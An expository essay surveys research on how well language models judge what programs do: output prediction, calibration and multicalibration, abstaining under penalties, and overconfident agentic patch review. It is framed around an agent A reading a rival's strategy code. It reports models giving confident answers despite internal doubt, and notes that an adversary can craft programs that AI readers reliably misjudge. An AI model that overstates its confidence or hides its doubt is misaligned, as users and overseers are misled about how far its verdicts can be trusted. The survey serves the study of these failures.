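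In RE2-Bench, models were less likely to predict a program's output correctly when the program was more complex, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.61 depending on the model. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link. The choice of programs probably explains the difference. RE2-Bench combines the simplest problems with the most complex and leaves out those in the middle, which strengthens correlations. Its complex programs also have more library calls and unfamiliar data types, so the correlation with cyclomatic complexity may partly reflect these features. Chen and colleagues looked for a link within each set of programs, and most of their programs were contest solutions that already had many branches.

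A can measure code length and complexity with an ordinary parser. Counting steps or decisions exactly requires running B's program, but the rules of the game can still limit the count. If B's program loops over the history of moves once per round, the loop runs for 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 iterations over ten rounds. If the number of iterations depends on what the program finds in A's source code, estimating it is much harder.

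### Correct answers without a correct trace

A model can correctly predict a program's output but not its intermediate steps. In Chen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 71.0% of long-run outputs right but only 39.8% of the variable values after the loop. Both tests used the same programs and inputs, so in at least 31% of cases the model got the output right and the variables wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the minimum is 13.5%.

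These gaps do not prove that a model's answers were contradictory. Each question went to a fresh session, and the questions about variables required several exact values. A model can also reach the right output by a shortcut, without working out the value of every variable. Still, a correct output is weak evidence that a model can follow a program's execution.

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid crediting incoherent simulations by counting a loop as correct only if the model predicted both the loop variable and the sequence the loop goes through. They also warn that some correct predictions on simple branches may be lucky guesses, because there are only two possible answers.

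Small changes to a program or its input can reveal whether a model depends on familiar details. GPT-5.2 predicted 99.1% of outputs correctly for CRUXEval's original inputs, but 79.6% for Spiess, Devanbu and Barr's altered inputs. For 56% of the functions, it was right on every input they tried, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. Renaming variables in the original functions, which leaves their behaviour unchanged, cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.2% to 75.8%. If a developer had set GPT-5.2's confidence to match its accuracy on the original benchmark, that confidence would have been about 20 points too high on the altered inputs.

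### Whether confidence falls too

These experiments on longer runs and more complex code recorded accuracy but not confidence. The closest evidence so far comes from DeepSeek-Reasoner, whose confidence fell far less than its accuracy when the task changed from predicting outputs to predicting next statements.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for a similar pattern across programming languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at something to overestimate how well they do it. The study gave six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. It defined difficulty by how rare a language is, not by program length. When the models stated their confidence, they were more overconfident on rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than on Python and JavaScript, where they were close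 to calibrated or underconfident. Weaker models were also more overconfident than stronger ones.

A model can produce this pattern just by stating the same confidence whatever its accuracy, so no psychological explanation is needed. If it states 85% for every language and is right 90% of the time on Python and 50% on COBOL, it is underconfident by 5 points on Python and overconfident by 35 on COBOL. According to the study, the effect may be purely statistical. Either way, the consequence for A is that the reader's confidence is least reliable where the reader is least accurate.

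The study's statistics are less convincing than its graphs. In its correlation tables, overestimation is stated confidence minus relative confidence, a score computed by asking the model which of two questions it is more confident about. This difference was larger where models performed better. One passage describes that as greater overestimation by stronger models, which contradicts the main finding. The researchers rescaled the relative confidence scores to run from 0 to 1, so they aren't probabilities of being right. The tables also give the same correlation, 0.775, and the same p-value, about 0.00000002, for the 37 languages and for the six models, but six models are too few to produce such a small p-value at that correlation.

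*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* asked models how confident they were that code they had generated was secure. Their confidence did not adjust enough to the harder tasks. The calibration error of their stated confidence was roughly three to four times as high for changes to whole software projects as for isolated functions. The two kinds of task came from different benchmarks, so size is not the only difference between them.

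### Calibration within groups of programs

A reader can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be overconfident on every hard program. Suppose it judges 200 programs and always states 80% confidence:

| Programs | Number | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80% | 95 | 95% |
| Hard | 100 | 80% | 65 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 80% | 160 | 80% |

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because underconfidence on the easy programs cancels overconfidence on the hard ones. This does little to protect A, because its rival B chooses which program to submit. If B submits only hard programs, a stated confidence of 80% will correspond to 65% accuracy. Platt scaling can't correct this, because it changes every stated confidence of 80% to the same new value, whether the program is easy or hard.

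Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each group of programs, as well as overall. The groups can overlap, so a program might belong to "long", "complex" and "written in Rust" at once. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, measure the error in a group g by

$$\mathrm{gASCE}(g) = \sum_m P(m \mid g)\,(\mathrm{acc}_{g,m} - \mathrm{conf}_{g,m})^2,$$

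where P(m | g) is the share of the group's answers in confidence bin m. In the example, each group has an error of 0.15² = 0.0225, although the overall calibration error is zero. A weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, asks only that each group's average confidence match its accuracy.

One procedure for multicalibration finds the combination of group and bin that contributes most to the error, shifts the confidence there to match the accuracy, and repeats until the remaining error is small enough. In the example, it would raise confidence on the easy programs from 80% to 95%, then lower it on the hard ones from 80% to 65%. This improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.1375 and the skill score from 0 to about 0.14. Unlike Platt scaling, it can also improve discrimination, because the group adds information missing from the original confidence.

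Campos and colleagues tested several ways to correct models' confidence in the code they generate. Three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote ten solutions to each problem in three benchmarks. The uncorrected confidence was the length-normalised probability of the whole output, including any reasoning. The researchers grouped solutions by code complexity or problem difficulty, code length, and programming language. If they used any of a problem's solutions for fitting, they kept all of that problem's solutions out of the test set.

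The simple procedure described above did worse than Platt scaling in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Campos and colleagues note that it can overfit when a combination of group and bin contains few answers. It may also have stopped too early. With their 20 bins, it stops once each group's error, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is at most 0.05. In the two-group example that product is about 0.011, so the procedure would stop before correcting anything.

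Two other methods worked better. One uses larger, overlapping bins, fits a curve to each correction, and stops when the Brier score on held-out problems no longer improves. Its skill score averaged 0.35 across the eight combinations, against 0.15 for Platt scaling and −0.73 for the original confidence, and it beat Platt scaling in all eight. The other adds a fixed amount to the confidence for each group a program belongs to, with the amounts chosen to minimise the Brier score. It achieves multiaccuracy rather than full multicalibration, but its skill score also averaged about 0.35.

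The gain was largest for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, where skill rose from 0.19 with Platt scaling to 0.76 with the length groups. When this model failed, it usually produced no usable code, and 91% of the code it did produce was correct. The length groups may therefore have helped mainly by identifying missing answers, which would not help in judging a rival's program.

The results by complexity come closer to showing whether confidence falls enough. The table gives the rough typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen3-Coder on McEval, a benchmark covering 40 programming languages. This gap is calculated as the square root of the group error.

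| Complexity | Original confidence | Platt scaling | Multicalibration with overlapping bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| Medium | 35 | 8 | 7 |
| High | 51 | 22 | 8 |

Confidence before correction was less accurate on more complex code, and Platt scaling still left a gap of about 22 points on the most complex programs. These results are for token-level confidence in code the model wrote itself, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to verdicts on a rival's code. They still show that an overall correction can leave most of the remaining error in the hardest group.

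Campos and colleagues tried grouping code by complexity, length and language. Language was the most useful on its own and complexity the least, but using all three worked best. Complexity and length overlapped, since longer code tends to be more complex. A would gain little from grouping by language if every program is in Python, but it could group programs by whether they contain a loop, use randomness or read the other player's code. Every group needs enough past judgements with known outcomes, so with a small record A would do better to start with a few broad groups and one adjustment for each.

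## Answering "unknown" when a program is too hard

However capable a reader is, it will be wrong about some programs unless it sometimes answers "unknown".

### Why no reader can be right about every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. A similar argument works for cooperation. Suppose A's reader always gives a verdict and B has a copy of it. B can submit this:

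```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    if reader(my_program_code) == "cooperates":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The program defects if the reader's verdict is "cooperates" and cooperates if the verdict is "defects". A language model may answer differently each time, so B's copy might disagree with A's, and A's reader would then be right, but only by luck. If the reader answers "unknown", the program returns "C" and the reader has made no mistake.

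Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, mention memory safety and program equivalence as examples. Cooperation is another example. For any program P, we can build a strategy that runs P and then returns "C". If a strategy that never halts counts as defecting, this one cooperates exactly when P halts, so a perfect judge of cooperation would also solve the halting problem.

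These theorems rule out a single method that is right about all programs. They don't imply that any particular program is impossible to judge, and they don't indicate how often a reader will be wrong on the programs it is given. If the game stops every program after a million steps and counts a timeout as "D", A can in principle find the right answer for any deterministic program by running it for that long.

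A method can avoid being wrong if it may answer "unknown". For example, it could run a program for a thousand steps, answer "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and answer "unknown" otherwise, though this would be useless for slow programs. FairBot's failed proof searches work in much the same way. Because of undecidability, a method that always replies must give some wrong verdicts or some "unknowns".

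### Coverage and the threshold for answering

Suppose a reader judges N programs and A accepts a verdict only if its confidence c is at least t. Coverage is the share of programs with an accepted verdict, and the error rate among answered cases, also called selective risk, is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t,\; y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}}$$

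If we accept every verdict from the varying reader in the first section, coverage is 100% and risk is 15%. If we accept only the seventy verdicts at 95% confidence, three of which were wrong, coverage falls to 70% and risk to 4.3%. Neither number means much alone, because a reader can reach very low risk by answering almost nothing.

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let a right verdict earn 1 point, "unknown" earn 0 and a wrong verdict lose λ points. If the verdict has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

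$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so A should accept all hundred of the varying reader's verdicts, for 85 − 15 = 70 points. At λ = 16 the threshold is 94.1%. Accepting all hundred would score 85 − 240 = −155 points, while accepting only the seventy confident verdicts would score 67 − 48 = 19. The rule needs calibrated confidence. The constant reader states 95% every time, so all hundred of its verdicts pass the 94.1% threshold and A loses 155 points.

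### Judging whether C programs terminate

Sultan and colleagues applied penalties like these to models judging existing code. They used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, in which software tools try to prove properties of programs. The programs averaged about 6,000 tokens, and roughly two-thirds terminate on every input. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and CWM (an open-weight model for research on code) in reasoning mode, and GPT-4o without reasoning for comparison.

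Each model read a program without running it and answered that it terminates on all inputs, that it can run forever on some input, or that the model could not tell. If the answer was that it can run forever, the model also had to supply a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can repeat endlessly. In one of the prompt's examples, a loop adds 2 to x for as long as x is even, so it never ends if x starts out even. A verification tool then checked the witness. The scores followed the competition's rules:

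| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "can run forever" with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "can run forever" with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

For a "terminates" verdict with probability p of being right, the expected score is positive when

$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{32}{34} \approx 94.1\%.$$

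For "can run forever", let v be the chance that a correct verdict comes with a valid witness. The condition becomes

$$vp - 16(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{16}{16+v}.$$

If every correct "does not terminate" verdict came with a valid witness, the break-even probability for that answer would be 94.1%, the same as for "terminates". But only 41% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts had a valid witness, which raises its break-even point to about 97.5%. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 25% and the break-even point is 98.5%. A calibrated GPT-5 should therefore answer "unknown" whenever it puts the probability of termination between about 2.5% and 94%.

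### How often models volunteered "unknown"

Sultan and colleagues scored both single answers and a voting scheme. For the voting scheme, they drew ten of a model's twenty answers to each program, kept the verdict if all ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown". They repeated the draw a hundred times and averaged the scores.

| Model | "Unknown", one answer | Wrong, one answer | Score, one answer | "Unknown", voting | Wrong, voting | Score, voting |
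|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 2% | 3,211 | 3% | 0% | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3% | 2% | 2,737 | 8% | 0% | 3,448 |
| CWM | 6% | 6% | 1,491 | 22% | 0% | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 12% | 225 | 23% | 1% | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 9% | −5,145 | 30% | 5% | 546 |

(Some of the study's appendix tables call the Qwen model Qwen3-30B.)

The "wrong" columns are estimates from the F1 scores that Sultan and colleagues report for each verdict. If a is the share of programs that correctly received a verdict and w is the share that received no correct verdict at all, then F1 = 2a/(2a + w), assuming that an "unknown" counts against both verdicts. Since the two correct shares and w add up to 1,

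$$w = \left(1 + \frac{F_T}{2(1-F_T)} + \frac{F_N}{2(1-F_N)}\right)^{-1},$$

where F_T and F_N are the F1 scores for "terminates" and "can run forever". For GPT-4o with voting, these are 0.73 and 0.50, so w is about 35%. Subtracting the 30% of programs marked "unknown" leaves 5% with a wrong verdict. The published scores are rounded, so each estimate could be off by a percentage point or so.

Answering "unknown" for every program would score 0. GPT-4o's single answers scored far below 0, and Qwen3-32B's scored barely above it, although most of Qwen3-32B's verdicts were right. The best conventional tool, PROTON, scored 3,685. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between PROTON and the second-best conventional tool, which scored 3,334.

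Small differences in score mean little, because the competition gives its four categories of program equal weight even though the smallest has 34 programs and the largest about 1,820. After weighting, one wrong answer of "terminates" lowers the score by about 548 points in the smallest category and about 10 in the largest. GPT-5's whole gain from voting was 309 points, less than the penalty for one such error in the smallest category.

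Models rarely answered "unknown", even though the prompt offered it as a null verdict, recommended it for cases they could not confidently determine, and stated that it would neither earn nor lose points. The prompt also warned that wrong answers lose points and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most. But it left out the penalties of 16 and 32, so models could not calculate the 94% threshold. Its two worked examples showed a program that terminates and one that doesn't, but none with the answer "unknown". The rates therefore show how often models answer "unknown" after a general warning, not how often they would if the prompt included the exact penalties.

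GPT-5's abstention rate of 0.5% may be close to reasonable, since about 98% of its verdicts were right, well above the 94% needed to break even. Qwen3-32B failed more clearly. It abstained on only 2% of programs, but about 88% of its verdicts were right, so many of them must have had less than a 94% chance of being correct. When asked repeatedly, it gave conflicting answers on 23% of programs, which is evidence of doubt that it rarely expressed in a single answer.

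GPT-4o answered "unknown" far more often than the other models but still had the worst score, because about one in eight of its remaining verdicts was wrong. When Sultan and colleagues split the programs into three equal groups by length, however, GPT-4o's single answers outscored Qwen3-32B's in the medium and long groups. They attribute this to its frequent "unknowns", which avoided penalties.

### Why unanimous answers can still be wrong

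Under voting, a model answers the same question several times, and the final answer is "unknown" unless 100% of the samples agree. How well this works depends on whether the model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. Suppose two hypothetical models judge programs that all terminate, and each is right in 90% of its single answers.

On every program, each of the scattered reader's answers has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. All ten answers are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and all ten are wrong about once in ten billion programs. Answering only when all ten agree cuts its coverage to 35% but raises its average score from −1.4 points per program (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 32) to about 0.7.

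The stubborn reader is right every time on 90% of the programs and wrong every time on the other 10%. Its ten answers for each program always agree, so voting produces no "unknowns" and its score stays at −1.4.

The four reasoning models' errors seem to have mostly varied from run to run, since requiring a unanimous vote removed nearly all their wrong verdicts. GPT-4o repeated some of its errors. Voting raised its "unknown" answers by only four percentage points, and it still gave a wrong verdict on about 5% of programs. Since it gave verdicts on 70% of the programs, about 7% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, close to the 6% error rate at which a "terminates" verdict stops being worth giving.

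Sultan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's small gain from voting as a sign of better calibration. The small gain shows that GPT-5's answers were consistent, and they were also mostly right, but the study collected no confidence numbers. A model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from voting, even if it is badly calibrated.

As described, the voting rule ignores samples that answered "unknown", so nine "unknowns" and one "terminates" would count as unanimous agreement that the program terminates. A safer rule would count each "unknown" as a disagreement. But requiring all ten samples to agree may discard many correct verdicts, and Sultan and colleagues suggest trying other levels of agreement.

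Models are more likely to share a mistake when a rival writes the program. The competition's programs, as Sultan and colleagues note, were not designed to be adversarial, but B can test drafts of its program on popular models and submit one that they misread every time. A unanimous "cooperates" would then be weak evidence about what B's program will do. A witness is better evidence because A can check it. If the reader claims that B's program defects after a certain history of moves, A can run the program on that history.

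### Evidence from outside code

A model might rarely answer "unknown" because it doesn't detect that a case is doubtful, or because it detects the doubt and gives a definite answer anyway. The termination study can't distinguish between these explanations. Experiments on general questions suggest that both happen, but none of them involve predicting what programs do.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer. One example gives a dog's medicine as 5 mg per kilogram and asks for the dose without mentioning the dog's weight. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters recognised such questions about equally well. Fine-tuning for reasoning made recognition worse, by 24% on average across two models compared with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models often invented the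 missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. (Another language model graded the responses, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.)

These were older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models abstained less well than human participants and versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. Training four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention performance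 by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

That remedy may not carry over to hard programs. A careful reader can notice early that a question is missing a number and so has no answer. A hard program usually does have a definite answer, and a model may only discover that it can't work it out after tracing the code for a long time. If the model stops early, it could answer "unknown" on programs it would have solved.

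Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used only questions that had answers, which is closer to A's problem. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 four-option factual questions right. When they then added a fifth option for abstaining to the same questions, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%.

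Confidence from the first round, computed from token probabilities and corrected using separate questions, was the best predictor of which questions GPT-4o would skip. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. In the scoring used earlier, this threshold corresponds to a penalty for a wrong answer about 3.3 times as large as the reward for a right one. An agent facing the termination penalties would need to be far more cautious. The threshold also depends on the prompt, which urged great care and falsely suggested that some questions had no correct option.

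Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction in its hidden states that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases, and shifted the states in either direction along it while the model answered. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the model's decision to abstain depends on something like confidence.

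But a model can use confidence and still abstain inefficiently. When GPT-4o was given the option to abstain, its right answers fell by 33.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22.9. Assuming the option did not change the answers it still gave, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered. It left more than half the questions unanswered for a small gain in accuracy. It also followed explicit thresholds poorly. Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer only above a given confidence. At a threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to skip as to answer a question on which it had 80% confidence.

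Stating the penalties as numbers doesn't reliably make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. They hardly ever abstained on school mathematics either. The penalties had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. So including the 16 and 32 in the termination prompt might have helped on the hardest programs, but it probably wouldn't have been enough.

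### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train reasoning models. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward to

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right answer}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{“I don't know”}\\ -\lambda & \text{wrong answer,}\end{cases}$$

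which is the scoring behind the threshold λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties and tested the copies on 2,538 hard mathematics problems:

| Penalty λ in training | Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
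| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 points and right answers by only 0.9. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but right answers by 19. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how heavily wrong answers count against right ones. If a wrong answer subtracts 16 times what a right one adds, as for "terminates" verdicts in the termination study, only the model trained with λ = 10 has a positive average score.

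A high penalty can also stop a model from answering at all. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model trained with λ = 1 cut its wrong answers from around 15% to below 2%, mostly by abstaining on the harder puzzles. With λ = 20, which sets a threshold of 95%, close to the one for termination, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every puzzle.

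Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* how such a collapse can happen. They reward success with 1, a safe fallback such as abstaining with c, and an error with 0, where c is between 0 and 1. Mohamadi and colleagues' reward, after adding a constant and rescaling, is the same with c = λ/(1 + λ), so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of success is above c. Early in training, a model rarely succeeds, so abstaining is better on most problems. Ordinary training increases the expected reward p_S + c·p_F, where p_S and p_F are the probabilities of success and fallback, and so pushes the model toward abstaining. Once the model almost always abstains, it almost never produces a success that could reinforce answering.

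Suppose success and error each have a probability of 1%, fallback has 98%, and c = 0.4. In a simple model that chooses among these three outcomes, the push towards success (the slope of the expected reward with respect to the score for success) is only 0.006. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E).$$

The slope is now about 0.59, or roughly a hundred times larger, because the logarithm of p_S falls steeply as success becomes rare.

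However, this objective lacks the sharp threshold. Suppose an attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability q. If q is at least c, the best policy is always to answer. If q is lower, the objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), which keeps the chance of an error at 1 − c. With c = 0.8, a model should still answer about a fifth of the time on a problem it has almost no chance of solving. In practice, a trained model may answer less often than this, since a problem with no successes in a batch of attempts does not push the model towards answering.

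Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with five values of c, each paired with an instruction. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the error rate was 79.1% when the model was told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% under the most cautious instruction, while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. The instruction had much more influence than in a similar experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model trained with varying penalties changed its abstention rate by 8 points.

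The remaining answers were still not very reliable. Under the boldest instruction, the model got 79.1% of the problems wrong, so it got at most 20.9% right, which means it got at most 17.8% right under the most cautious instruction. The cautious model answered no more than 27% of the problems, and at least a third of those answers were wrong. It had learned to skip most problems it couldn't solve, but A could not treat the fact that it answered as evidence that its verdict was 94% likely to be right.

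Caution doesn't always reduce successes. In Minesweeper, the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board. A model trained with c = 0.5 hit mines in 6.0% of games instead of 17.0%, and completed 77.4% instead of 67.4%. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to play safely also led the model to positions that were easier to win from.

An "unknown" can also lose its value if the user repeats the question until the model gives another answer. Mohamadi and colleagues asked their λ = 1 puzzle model the same question up to 64 times and kept the first answer that wasn't "I don't know". Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong ones rose from 3% to 7%. That may be a good trade for a puzzle. But if A keeps asking about B's program until the reader answers "cooperates", A is selecting for a sample that overlooked any betrayal in the program.

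Neither study trained models to judge code. Strategy programs would suit this kind of training, because a developer can usually run them to check whether a verdict was right. But the reader would learn to abstain on programs like those it had trained on, and B could still write a hard program that looks easy.

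## Confidence when reviewing code another agent wrote

Code review is closer to A's task than predicting the output of a short function is. The code is longer, another agent wrote it, and the reviewer has to decide whether it does what it appears to do. With no single input to trace, the reviewer has to think of cases where the code might go wrong, much as A has to think of histories after which B's program would defect. But a reviewer usually has a description of what the code should do, and its author wants it to work, whereas A has no trusted description of B's program, and B may benefit if A misreads it.

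### Three models reviewing a hundred patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. Each model attempted every task, and the benchmark's tests determined which patches worked. A separate agent built on the same model estimated each patch's probability of success. This reviewer had not written the patch, but it may have been prone to the same mistakes as the agent that had.

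The researchers asked for estimates at different stages. Before the coding agent started, the estimating agent saw only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25, 50 and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. It could search the project's files but couldn't run anything, so it is a reader in the sense used here.

The results for finished patches were poor. The skill scores below are calculated from the published Brier scores and success rates.

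| Model | Patches that worked | Average confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 | −2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 | −0.8 |

A constant forecast equal to the success rate would easily have beaten all three models. Gemini's confidence was extreme and almost unrelated to whether a patch worked. Its scores are roughly what we would expect if it had given 77 patches a 100% chance of working and the other 23 a 0% chance, and about 22% of the patches in each group had worked.

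Estimates made during the work show how a low ECE can mislead. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Halfway through, its ECE was only 0.19, about half its ECE for finished patches, because its average confidence had moved closer to the true success rate of 27%. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on tasks that the coding agent went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

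Other experiments on agents found weak confidence estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, although it was useful for ranking. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' data analyses and code, then estimated how often a repeat analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. It was judging how stable the conclusion was, not whether the code was correct. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequencies at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it didn't.

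### Whether seeing the patch helps

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, reviewers that had seen the patch tended to be slightly worse at separating successes from failures than reviewers that had seen only the task, although the extra information should have helped. The table gives AUROCs with the 95% intervals that the researchers report.

| Model | Before the work | Ordinary review of the patch | Review that searches for bugs |
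|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

One explanation is that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task difficult. For a task to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work began, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave it an 82% chance, but it failed.

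The intervals are about 25 points wide because each model produced only 22 to 35 working patches, and none of the differences between estimates before and after the work is statistically significant. All three models did better before the work, but chance alone would produce that result one time in eight if the models' results were independent, and they are not fully independent because the models attempted the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also conclude that seeing the patch made calibration worse, but this was clearly true only for GPT, whose ECE rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Claude's was almost unchanged, and Gemini's improved from 0.77 to 0.66 because its estimates before the work had averaged 99%.

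Results from a larger experiment were more mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their chance of success as they worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of changes to real projects. Four of the ten separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step. These models were judging their own work, not reviewing another agent's patch, but the result shows that seeing the finished code doesn't always make judgement worse. The safer conclusion for A is that reading a plausible program can raise a reader's confidence a lot without making its verdict much more accurate.

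### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the probability that the patch was correct. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failing patches that received at least 70% confidence dropped from 72% to 45%. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

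The bug-hunting prompt worked well on a patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch, which failed, added an identifier to a list of fields to fetch. An ordinary reviewer found that this matched how the code handled other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

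However, a lower ECE could also come from lowering every estimate. Most patches failed and the models were overconfident, so subtracting 15 points from each estimate would have helped without any bug-hunting. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell on working and failing patches:

| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
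| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt mostly lowered all its estimates together. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews did much better, with an ECE of 0.01, though giving every patch 35% would have achieved an ECE of zero. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failing patches than on passing ones. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the prompt uncovered real information about the patches.

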